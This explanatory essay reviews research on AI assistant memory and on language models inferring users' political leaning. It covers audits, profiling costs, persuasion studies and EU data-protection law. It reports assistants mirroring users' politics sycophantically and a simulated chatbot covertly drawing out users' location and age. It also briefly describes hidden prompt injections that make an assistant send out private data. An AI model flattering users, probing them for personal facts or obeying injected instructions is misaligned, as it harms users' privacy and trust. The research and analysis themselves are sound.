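A language model doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next by itself. Assistant memory is software that stores information from earlier chats and gives it to the model again later. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied ChatGPT's saved memories, which work roughly like this:

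1. The user sends a message, for example a request for help planning a door-knocking schedule for Saturday.
2. The model decides whether the message contains anything useful for future conversations. The user can ask it to remember something, but doesn't have to.
3. If so, the model writes a short statement, such as "User is organising volunteers for a local campaign", and sends it to a storage tool called "bio".
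4. In later chats, the software adds the saved statements to the text that the model processes along with the new question.
5. The model generates its answer from all of this. If the user asks whom to vote for, the statement about the campaign is part of the input, even though the question didn't mention it.

ChatGPT also combines information from past conversations, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A detail can therefore influence an answer even if the user never asked ChatGPT to remember it.

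Dash and colleagues studied data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of it under European law. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in total. 84 memories, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. The true share of unrequested memories may be a little lower, since a search for set phrases misses requests that are worded differently.

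OpenAI tells users that it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details on its own initiative. To check this, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o look for what European law calls special category data, which includes political opinions, religion and health. It found such data in about 144 memories (7%), and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. Health came up in 61% of these memories, so at most about 56, under 3% of all memories, could have had a political opinion as their only sensitive detail. Those 56 also include any memories that mentioned religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation but not health.

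Explicit political opinions thus seem to be rare in saved memories, although GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. But a memory can be evidence of someone's leaning without containing an opinion. Separate entries about a truck, a church and a tight budget wouldn't count as political data, yet a language model could combine them to infer a leaning. A memory can also mention politics without being evidence of the user's leaning. One was about the Senate's power to dissolve the House, but only within a model that the user was building.

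GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories restated or paraphrased the user's words, 14% followed logically from them, and 9% had weak or no support. In one of the weakly supported cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. ChatGPT could make the same mistake when a user asks for arguments against a carbon tax, and save that the user opposes one, though Dash and colleagues don't report such a case. If ChatGPT infers political leaning at all, it probably does so more when it uses several memories to write an answer than when it saves a memory.

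### Guessing politics from real chats

Testing such guesses requires chat histories from people whose politics are known. In a study by Zaman and Garimella, 212 Indian participants donated their Google and YouTube histories and reported their vote in the 2024 general election. The researchers gave each history to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it to choose between the ruling party, the main opposition and another party.

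| History given to the model | Weighted F1 for vote |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.29 |

Conversations were the most informative of the four, but 0.52 may not be a good score. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. If a share $p$ of people voted for the most popular option, a program that always names it scores

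$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

This is 0.33 if half of the participants voted for the most popular option, and 0.52 if about two thirds did. The model's guesses were therefore better than this simple rule only if that option got less than about two thirds of the votes.

Some of the correct answers may also have come from users stating their politics directly, rather than from inference. Zaman and Garimella first removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity, but the filter's instruction didn't mention politics. Messages in which users told ChatGPT how they voted could have stayed in.

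The same model made stereotyped errors about other characteristics. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it placed many Nigerian and Pakistani users in the United States or Britain. A model that assumes a Pakistani engineer is American could then interpret the engineer's opinions in terms of American parties.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked users to judge models' guesses about their politics. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave each student's conversation to GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and asked each model to describe the student's politics in up to 100 words. GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions were judged somewhat accurate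 for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%. Both models declined to guess much more often about politics than about personality, probably because few of the conversations involved politics.

This is an easier test than naming a party, because a paragraph can be hedged. Many students would find "pragmatic, with a concern for fairness and affordability" somewhat accurate. Seventeen of the 38 students called themselves liberal or very liberal, so describing everyone as a liberal would also have been right for 45%.

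### Inferences from the rest of the phone

Assistants increasingly have access to more than chats. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history and that Meta's assistant uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what language models could infer from the data on a phone. Their app, Priva-See, collected contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos from each of 465 Americans. Two Llama models generated inferences from the data, which were then narrowed to the five about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

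Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Only 56 inferences, or 2.4%, were about politics, and Radway and colleagues give no separate accuracy for them. The five places also had to cover finances, health and everything else, so the models may have been able to guess someone's politics more often than they did.

The published examples vary in how much guessing they involved. One required little, because the person had contacts labelled "Precinct Chair" and "Democratic Poll Greeting", from which the model inferred strong ties to the Democratic party. In another, the model used the voting history of the user's neighbourhood to infer that they were probably a Democrat.

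### The Princeton audit

None of these experiments tested what happens when people use an assistant normally and nobody asks it to guess their politics. The Princeton audit came closer by testing people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, and the researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT.

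Each participant installed a browser extension that sent a set of election questions through their account. The set covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration (for example, the effects of tariffs) and local election news. It also included requests for voting advice, such as whom to choose if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants could read the answers and hide any part before sharing them.

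Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They didn't know whether memory had been on. The repeated questions were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. If $s_{\text{on}}$ is the slant of an answer with memory and $s_{\text{off}}$ and $s'_{\text{off}}$ are the slants of two answers without it, the comparison can be written as

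$$D=\mathbb{E}\,|s_{\text{on}}-s_{\text{off}}|-\mathbb{E}\,|s_{\text{off}}-s'_{\text{off}}|$$

The second term is the ordinary variation between answers. $D$ was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.001).

A positive $D$ could arise simply because memory makes ChatGPT's answers more erratic, so the direction of the change is better evidence of whether they follow the user's politics. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side, so Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones. The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker (p < 0.05).

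The shift is small, about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, which is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point while the rest stay the same. If a Democrat and a Republican asked the same question, memory would widen the gap between their answers by about 0.17 points on average. The change could be larger for a few people, such as those who discuss politics with ChatGPT every day.

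The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone barely changed either, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. Users would have trouble noticing this because they would normally see only one version of an answer.

The Center says its analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The comparison also leaves out any personalisation that doesn't depend on memory. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, and both can be clues to their politics.

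### Had ChatGPT inferred the users' politics?

The shift towards the user's party has at least three possible explanations. Some participants may have told ChatGPT which party they support, and ChatGPT may have inferred it for others. It may also have adapted to people's interests without using their political leaning. For example, it could tell a farmer how tariffs affect soybean exports and a steelworker how they protect steel mills. The judges might rate the first answer as more Democratic and the second as more Republican. If farmers tend to vote Democratic and steelworkers Republican, the answers would then match the users' parties. To separate these explanations, researchers could test whether the shift remains among participants with no political statements in their histories.

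Experiments with invented users give researchers more control over what the assistant knows. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* put remarks by made-up characters, which hinted at their politics without stating them, into ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions. ChatGPT's answers matched the implied views, with different reasoning and vocabulary for different characters. ChatGPT can therefore adapt to a user's politics without an explicit label, at least when the remarks are written to convey a leaning. The answers for a Democratic character with custom instructions were the closest to those for a neutral one. If ChatGPT's default answers are already nearer to what Democrats get, personalisation may change answers more for Republicans.

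Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each invented user revealed their politics in small talk, asked for the system's position on a topic, pressed twice for a direct answer, and at the end asked it to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. Timoneda describes a system's political behaviour as a policy

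$$\pi(e,s,\tau\mid u,t)$$

where $u$ is the user's political identity as inferred from the conversation and $t$ is the topic. The policy determines whether the system takes a position ($e$), which one it takes ($s$), and what it conveys indirectly, for instance through the way it refuses ($\tau$). If the system treats everyone alike, $u$ makes no difference.

On abortion, the user's identity mattered a great deal for some systems:

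| System | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT | Took a position and mirrored every user's view |
| Grok | Agreed with conservatives, gave liberals centrist answers |
| Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else |
| Gemma | Refused to take a position with anyone |

Claude didn't adopt the conservatives' views, but it was far more likely to answer them at all, a difference that measuring slant alone would miss. The systems were much firmer on climate change and Nazism, where five of the six kept the same position regardless of who was asking. Every system adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the tendency to agree with users isn't limited to politics. Timoneda attributes this tendency partly to training, in which human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

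GPT's mirroring looks much stronger than the small shift in the Princeton audit. The scripted users had just expressed their politics in the same conversation and then insisted on a direct answer, whereas most of what ChatGPT had stored about the Princeton participants was probably unrelated to politics. The two studies therefore measure different things, and the Princeton audit is closer to everyday use.

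The clearest sign of inference in Timoneda's experiment came when users who had talked about abortion asked about gun control, on which they had revealed no opinion. Grok still adapted its answer to their politics. It must have connected one set of opinions to another, although it may only have reproduced the way American opinions on guns and abortion go together, without first classifying the users as, for example, conservative. Because they had already expressed some political opinions in the chat, the result doesn't show that Grok would do the same for someone who had mentioned only nonpolitical details, such as a truck and a church.

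An audit of one version of an assistant may be a poor guide to how the next version behaves. On abortion, Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives.

Jain and colleagues tested this with students' real conversations. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with access to the student's two-week conversation and once without. The students, who didn't know which was which, rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own views. Access to the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it brought the explanations closer to the student's views when the model had described their politics accurately. Access raised ratings more among students who found the model's description very accurate than among those whose politics it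 had declined to guess, by about 0.24 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.40 with Claude.

This fits the idea that a model has to work out someone's politics before it can mirror them, but doesn't prove it, because conversations that make a person's politics easy to guess probably contain more political statements, which the model could echo directly. The experiment also didn't test stored memories, which may have stronger effects than the full conversations it used. When the same team tested personal advice, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a short profile distilled from the student's chats made it 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user, compared with 12 points for the full conversation. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The study didn't test profiles on political questions.

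### What the model represents about its user

Asking a model to guess someone's politics shows what it can infer, but not whether it makes the same inference when it answers a question about tariffs. To test for this, researchers can record the numbers the model computes internally while it processes conversations from many users with a known characteristic. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the characteristic from those numbers. The probe can be the same logistic regression that classifies posts by their word counts, with the internal numbers in place of the counts. If the probe can predict the characteristic for new users, the internal numbers contain information about it, even when nobody has asked the model for a guess.

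Radway and colleagues cite research that found such internal representations of the user and linked them to how models treat different people. In one of these studies, from 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open chat model. Political leaning was not among these characteristics. The researchers also built a dashboard that let people see and change the estimates, and changing them altered the model's answers.

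Being able to change the model's internal estimates matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A convincing test for politics would need chats from people who had told researchers their leaning but had not told the assistant. If a probe could identify a user's leaning before any political question came up, and changing that estimate changed the model's answer to a later question about tariffs, the model would be inferring the user's politics and using the inference in its answers.

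## What do language models add to the risk of political profiling?

Language models let far more people guess someone's political leaning, even if they guess no better than trained classifiers, because using them takes no labelled data or technical skill. Having a model read someone's posts costs less than a cent. The added risk depends on who is guessing and what they already know. An American campaign that can look up party registrations gains little, but someone who wants to identify opponents on an anonymous forum gains more. The guess seems to help surprisingly little with persuasion, since messages fitted to the recipient work about as well as good general ones.

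### Who makes the guess

An outsider can paste someone's posts into a model. The company that runs an assistant can analyse the conversations it stores. A third party can read what an assistant has written for someone and look for signs of that person's politics.

Language models make the biggest difference for the outsider, who ten years ago would have needed thousands of labelled users and the skill to fit a classifier to them. The target doesn't have to use AI, so Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify the victim of this kind of inference as a bystander.

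Operators have always had engineers who could train a classifier, but users' long chat histories give them new text to analyze. According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 the major providers all trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out, and Anthropic had extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who didn't. An operator could also steer a conversation towards revealing topics. Staab, Vero and colleagues simulated this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They gave GPT-4 the hidden task of finding out a user's location, age and sex during friendly small talk, while other copies of GPT-4 played users who were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time. The experiment did not involve real people or politics.

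The third party has the least to work with. If memory shifts an assistant's answers towards the user's own side, each answer carries a trace of the user's politics, but in the Princeton audit the trace was faint. Answers to Democrats and Republicans differed by about 0.2 standard deviations. If slant follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, someone who guesses the user's party from one answer will be right

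$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{2}\right)\approx 54\%$$

of the time. A more serious problem would be an assistant that passes on the stored information itself. Mireshghallah and Li describe how an outsider can hide instructions in material that an assistant processes, so that it sends out the user's private data. A memory about organising volunteers for a campaign would then reach the outsider without any inference.

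### Why the added risk may be small

In many American states, campaigns can already look up a voter's party registration. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included party among the traits in their experiment partly because real voter databases contain it. Registration is also better evidence than a guess from posts about trucks and camping, because voters declare it themselves. In states without party registration, data brokers sell estimates of voters' party affiliation.

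Classifiers can also infer political leaning without any text. In 2013, nearly ten years before ChatGPT was released, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel fitted simple classifiers to the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. They reported distinguishing Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. That figure is an AUC, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 77%. This is still a good score for classifiers that used only Likes.

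These older methods leave gaps, though. American voter files don't cover other countries and are little use for profiling someone who writes under a pseudonym. Facebook has since cut off most outside access to people's Likes. A language model may therefore be the first practical way for a stranger to guess the politics of people who use a pseudonym or live where party membership is private.

### What a general model makes easier

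Lee and colleagues argue that profiling used to require experts with large training sets and now takes only a simple prompt. The difference is greatest when someone wants to infer several traits. A classifier trained on party labels can't identify a person's religion, so its owner has to find another set of labelled users and train another classifier, whereas someone using a language model only has to change a word in the prompt.

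Staab and colleagues tested part of this argument using American census records. They trained a separate classifier for each of five characteristics, on roughly 100,000 records, and compared it with GPT-4, which was given no examples. GPT-4 almost matched the classifiers on place of birth, income and gender, and on all five characteristics it did better than guessing the most common answer every time. The inputs were facts such as occupation and working hours, not posts. On tweets, GPT-4 identified the author's gender correctly 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the best specialised program in a 2018 competition. This comparison is only approximate because the competition used a different test sample.

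Their main experiment became the standard reference for how far the cost of profiling had fallen. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and had models guess eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Political leaning was not one of them. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The GPT-4 run took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Two of the researchers had spent 112 hours on the same profiles, which would have cost around $2,250 at $20 an hour.

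The researchers' own labels were treated as the right answers, so 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web. They kept only labels they were fairly sure of, from forums they had picked as likely to contain personal details, so many Reddit users would be harder to profile. The savings are relative to human labour. A fitted classifier is faster and cheaper to run than GPT-4, so these figures don't show that language models are the cheapest way to profile people at scale.

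There is less evidence that one tool works for every language and platform. Törnberg's 11-country test covered only politicians. A model will always produce an answer for ordinary users of smaller languages, but nobody seems to have checked how often that answer is right.

### What a million guesses would cost

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If $N$ people each have $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens of posts and the model writes $T_{\text{out}}$ tokens about each of them, the total cost is

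$$C=N\left(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give prices for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of $0.626 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. With 100 comments of 50 tokens each, a person's posts come to 5,000 tokens. Processing the posts of a million people would therefore cost $3,130. A one-word answer adds almost nothing, but if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person, that adds $5,000 and brings the total to $8,130.

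A trained classifier costs almost nothing to run, so its main expense is the labelled data. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues paid their survey participants about $11,800. At the prices above, classifying a group with a language model would cost less than buying those labels if the group had fewer than about 1.5 million people, or 3.8 million if the model skips the reasoning. Labels scraped from profiles are cheaper than survey labels, but collecting them takes time and skill. A government classifying a whole population might therefore still prefer a trained classifier, but someone curious about the 500 members of a local forum can use a language model for about $4.

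Getting the posts may be harder than analysing them. Retrieving tweets from a million users would have taken a month at the rate Twitter allowed when Pelrine and colleagues collected their data. Access has since become more expensive, and Staab and colleagues gave up on rebuilding several older Twitter datasets because of the price. An assistant's operator doesn't have this problem, since it already stores the conversations.

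Detailed profiles cost far more per person but are still cheap. Chen and colleagues built a program that starts from a name and an employer or university, searches the web, follows links between accounts and analyses photos. It costs under $3 per person. In a test on 30 volunteers, it took about six minutes per person and found an average of 68 facts, which the volunteers judged 92% accurate. About half of the people in the study were scholars, who tend to have a lot about them online, and the study reports no separate figure for politics. Profiling a million people this way would cost up to $3 million, so the method is more practical for someone targeting an individual, such as a stalker, than for a campaign.

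### Does knowing someone's leaning help to persuade them?

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write a 200-word argument for each of several thousand Americans while they took a survey. For some participants, the model received one to nine facts about them, such as their party, ideology, age or religion. Others got an argument written without personal information, or one fitted to traits they didn't have. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for a position, compared with people who read no message.

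| Issue | Fitted to the person | General message | Fitted to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the general message did slightly better than the tailored one, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Tailoring a message to a person's political party worked no better than tailoring it to any other trait.

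A campaign that relies on guesses will also send some people a message fitted to the wrong traits. Let $T$ be the effect of a correctly fitted message, $W$ the effect of a wrongly fitted one and $G$ the effect of a general one. Fitting pays off only if the accuracy of the guesses is above

$$a^{*}=\frac{G-W}{T-W}$$

With the averages in the table, $a^{*}$ is 1.8. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so even perfect knowledge wouldn't help. The estimates are too uncertain to take this number literally, and the wrong traits in the experiment were not always political, but the formula shows why errors matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found something similar for charity appeals. Wrongly personalised messages consistently did worse than general ones, while correctly personalised messages raised more money in only one of two studies.

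Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), reject the conclusion that personalisation doesn't work. They had tested one model with one type of instruction, and they expected later experiments to find an advantage. They also cite earlier work by Ben Tappin and colleagues, where microtargeting helped, but only on some issues.

A much larger study has since found that personalisation gives a small advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no version of it added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling the model to focus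 on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The 0.43 points may overstate the value of knowing someone's leaning, because the models also had the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some had details such as age. But even without a profile, the models could adapt to what participants said in conversation. The gain from a profile might be larger for a leaflet or an advertisement, where the recipient can't reply. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

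*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), often cited as evidence that microtargeting with AI works, matched advertisements to personality, not to political leaning. ChatGPT rewrote real political advertisements to appeal to people who were high or low in openness to new experiences. Participants found an advertisement slightly more persuasive when it matched their personality. In a simulation based on the results, a match instead of a typical mismatch led an extra 2,490 out of every 100,000 people to rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale. The study measured only these ratings, not changes in opinions or votes. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the benefit of matching.

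### Choosing whom to contact

Campaigns can use a guess about someone's politics to decide who receives a message, as well as to rewrite the message. *Who Do Parties Target?*, which covers Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 113 national elections between 2020 and 2022, describes digital targeting as nearly universal. According to *Preaching to the choirs* (2026), research suggests that campaigns use targeting more to mobilise existing supporters than to win over new ones, although most of that research is American.

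For mobilising supporters, even a mediocre guess is useful. Suppose a campaign contacts $n$ people in an evenly divided area, and each contact raises the chance that the person votes by $t$. If the campaign identifies supporters with accuracy $a$, its net gain in votes is

$$V=nt(2a-1)$$

If a campaign contacts 1,000 people and raises their turnout by two percentage points, choosing them at random gains nothing, because it brings out as many opponents as supporters. Identifying supporters with 65% accuracy gives a net gain of six votes, and 80% accuracy gives twelve. The persuasion experiments don't measure this benefit because they didn't select participants by their politics. The same calculation applies to a campaign that tries to discourage its opponents from voting.

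American campaigns can often get this benefit from voter files. Elsewhere, a language model could supply a guess that campaigns previously lacked, but they would still have to reach the person, and they can't visit an anonymous Reddit user at home. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that fears about AI in the 2024 elections were overblown, partly because it is difficult to reach the intended audience.

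### Surveillance, harassment and self-censorship

The small effects in the persuasion experiments don't reduce the risk of an official using profiling to list opponents, because that doesn't require persuading anyone. Governments have already used AI to search posts for political views. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using it to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That involves looking for a stated opinion on one subject, which is easier than inferring someone's party from posts about other things.

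There is also some evidence of harassment, though not for political reasons. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. The commenters described feeling helpless, and the researchers link such compiling to doxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment. The complaints came from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how common the problem is.

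Leaks can expose an operator's data to outsiders. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok became accessible through public links and that over 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details appeared on criminal marketplaces. Anyone who obtained such chats could have used a model to guess the users' politics, but there is no sign that anyone did.

There seems to be no documented case of someone using a language model to uncover a political leaning that a person had kept private and then punishing or harassing them for it. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such cases could easily go unnoticed. A rejected job applicant, for example, would not normally find out what the employer typed into a chatbot, and the employer has no reason to publish it.

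People may stop posting if they merely think that someone could profile them, even if no one misuses the technology. There is evidence that surveillance in general leads to self-censorship. Jon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Whether political inference by language models has a similar effect is unknown. After seeing their profiles, some of Chen and colleagues' volunteers stopped posting on the platforms that had revealed the most about them. The researchers count this as a success for privacy, but people who did the same to hide how they vote would be giving up part of their public life.

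## What does the law say about inferred political opinions?

In the European Union, labelling an identifiable person "probably conservative" counts as processing data about their political opinions, even if the label is wrong. A company or party usually needs the person's explicit consent to do this. American law mostly allows it. The biggest uncertainty in Europe is how far the protection extends to people who post in public.

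### Article 9 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, public or not. Whoever collects, stores or analyses such information needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, also prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs and several other traits unless an exception applies.

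Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, so a company can't justify political profiling by its business needs alone. The relevant exceptions are:

- explicit consent for a specified purpose
- a non-profit body with a political aim, such as a party, handling data about its own members and regular contacts
- data that the person has "manifestly made public"
- substantial public interest, if an EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards.

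Spain tried to use the last of these in a 2018 law that let parties collect people's political opinions during election campaigns, but its Constitutional Court struck the provision down in 2019 because it didn't specify the safeguards.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. Someone who privately asks a chatbot how a neighbour probably votes is therefore likely to be exempt, but would lose the exemption by posting the answer online.

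### Does a guess "reveal" an opinion?

"Revealing" could mean that the data must state an opinion, or only that someone can infer it from the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) chose the broader reading in 2022 in *OT* (Case C‑184/20). Lithuania required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, these included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often infer someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, by comparison or deduction.

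The ruling makes it hard to avoid Article 9 by deleting obvious fields such as "party". The law firm VBB warns in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that an organisation must also check whether its system uses proxies for sensitive traits. A classifier that gives "church" and "truck" positive weights to predict a party is using those words as proxies.

A guess from posts is much less certain than one from a partner's name. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders, the Court treated the orders as health data even though customers might have been buying the medicine for someone else. But it set no minimum probability for an inference to count. If every weak clue counted, nearly all posts would be sensitive data, since most words are slightly more common on one political side.

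For most purposes this problem disappears once a program produces a label, because "Republican" is plainly about a political opinion even if the post about the truck isn't. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on social media targeting that sorting users by supposed political belief counts as processing special category data, whether or not the result is true.

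In 2023, the CJEU confirmed in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21) that Article 9 of the GDPR covers sensitive information even when it is wrong. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps without users' consent. The CJEU ruled that Article 9 applies if such processing allows sensitive information to be revealed about anyone, whether or not they use Facebook. Because the information doesn't have to be correct, a company accused of profiling someone can't demand that they prove how they vote. The prohibition also applies if the company didn't set out to obtain the information.

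Under the judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the prohibition also applies to the whole set. A long chat history is likely to include at least a few messages about politics, so the ruling, taken literally, means that a chatbot operator needs an Article 9 exception to store almost any long history. But the Court was dealing with advertising data, and no ruling seems to have applied this to an assistant.

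### Austrian Post's computed party affinities

The litigation against Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, is the closest real case to a program that infers political leaning. From 2017 the company used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' affinity for political parties from social and demographic characteristics, in order to sell addresses for targeted advertising. It argued that the estimates were statistics about groups, not personal data. Austria's Supreme Court disagreed in 2021 and treated them as data about individuals' political opinions.

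One man was insulted that the algorithm had linked him to a party and sued for €1,000, even though the company hadn't passed the label on to anyone. The Austrian court asked the CJEU whether he was entitled to compensation. In 2023, the CJEU held in case C-300/21 that a GDPR violation alone doesn't entitle someone to compensation. A claimant must show actual damage, which can be emotional and has no minimum level of seriousness. The Court didn't rule on whether a computed party affinity falls under Article 9, though the case is often cited as if it had.

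Austria's data protection authority fined the company €18 million in 2019, but a court annulled the fine the following year because of a procedural fault.

### When has someone made their politics public?

Someone who writes "I vote Green" on an open profile has made that opinion public, and Article 9 doesn't stop others from using it, though they still need a legal basis under Article 6. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that visiting a party's website doesn't make a preference public. Clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has deliberately chosen, with full knowledge of the settings, to show the like to an unlimited number of people.

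In the CJEU case *Schrems v Meta* (2024), Facebook had shown the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems an advertisement for an Austrian politician because he resembled users who had "liked" that politician. It had also shown him advertisements aimed at gay men, based on an analysis of his interests. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that even if this made his orientation public, it didn't entitle Meta to collect other data about it from outside websites and apps and use them for advertising. It also held that a platform can't use all its data for advertising indefinitely and without distinguishing between types of data.

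None of these rulings settles how the law treats a program that infers an unstated leaning from public posts. A campaign could argue that if the truck post is sensitive because it indirectly reveals a political opinion, then its author chose to publish sensitive data. The reply is that the author published facts about a truck, a church and a holiday, and can't have made the label "Republican" public because the program produced it later. This reply is stronger, because the Court interprets the exceptions narrowly and refused in *Schrems* to treat one public statement as permission for wider profiling. But the Court has not yet decided such a case, so the campaign's argument remains open.

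### Political advertising and biometric data

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, adds rules for political advertising. An advertiser or platform may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if all three of these conditions are met:

1. The organisation responsible collected the data from the person concerned.
2. The person gave explicit consent to the use of the data for political advertising in particular.
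3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling based on special category data.

The third condition applies even with consent, so a party can't use inferred leanings to choose who sees its advertisements on a social network. The regulation exempts internal messages to party members and newsletters that people have subscribed to.

The targeting rules don't cover a list of doors to knock on, which the GDPR still governs. They also don't cover an assistant's ordinary answers unless these amount to political advertising, so they wouldn't apply to the small slant that the Princeton audit found with ChatGPT's memory turned on.

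Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by political opinion. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images as an example. The ban covers a system that guesses users' politics from their faces in profile photos, but not one that guesses from the text below the photo, because the words and their meaning are not biometric data. Voices and typing rhythms could be, so an assistant might break the ban by inferring politics from how a user sounds, but not by inferring it from a transcript.

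The Act also places additional obligations on systems intended to influence how people vote, which it classes as high-risk. It exempts tools for organising campaigns if voters aren't directly exposed to the output. A program that only sorts residents into likely supporters and opponents would probably be exempt.

### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the digital omnibus. An earlier leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have excluded many inferences. The Commission dropped that limit from the published proposal.

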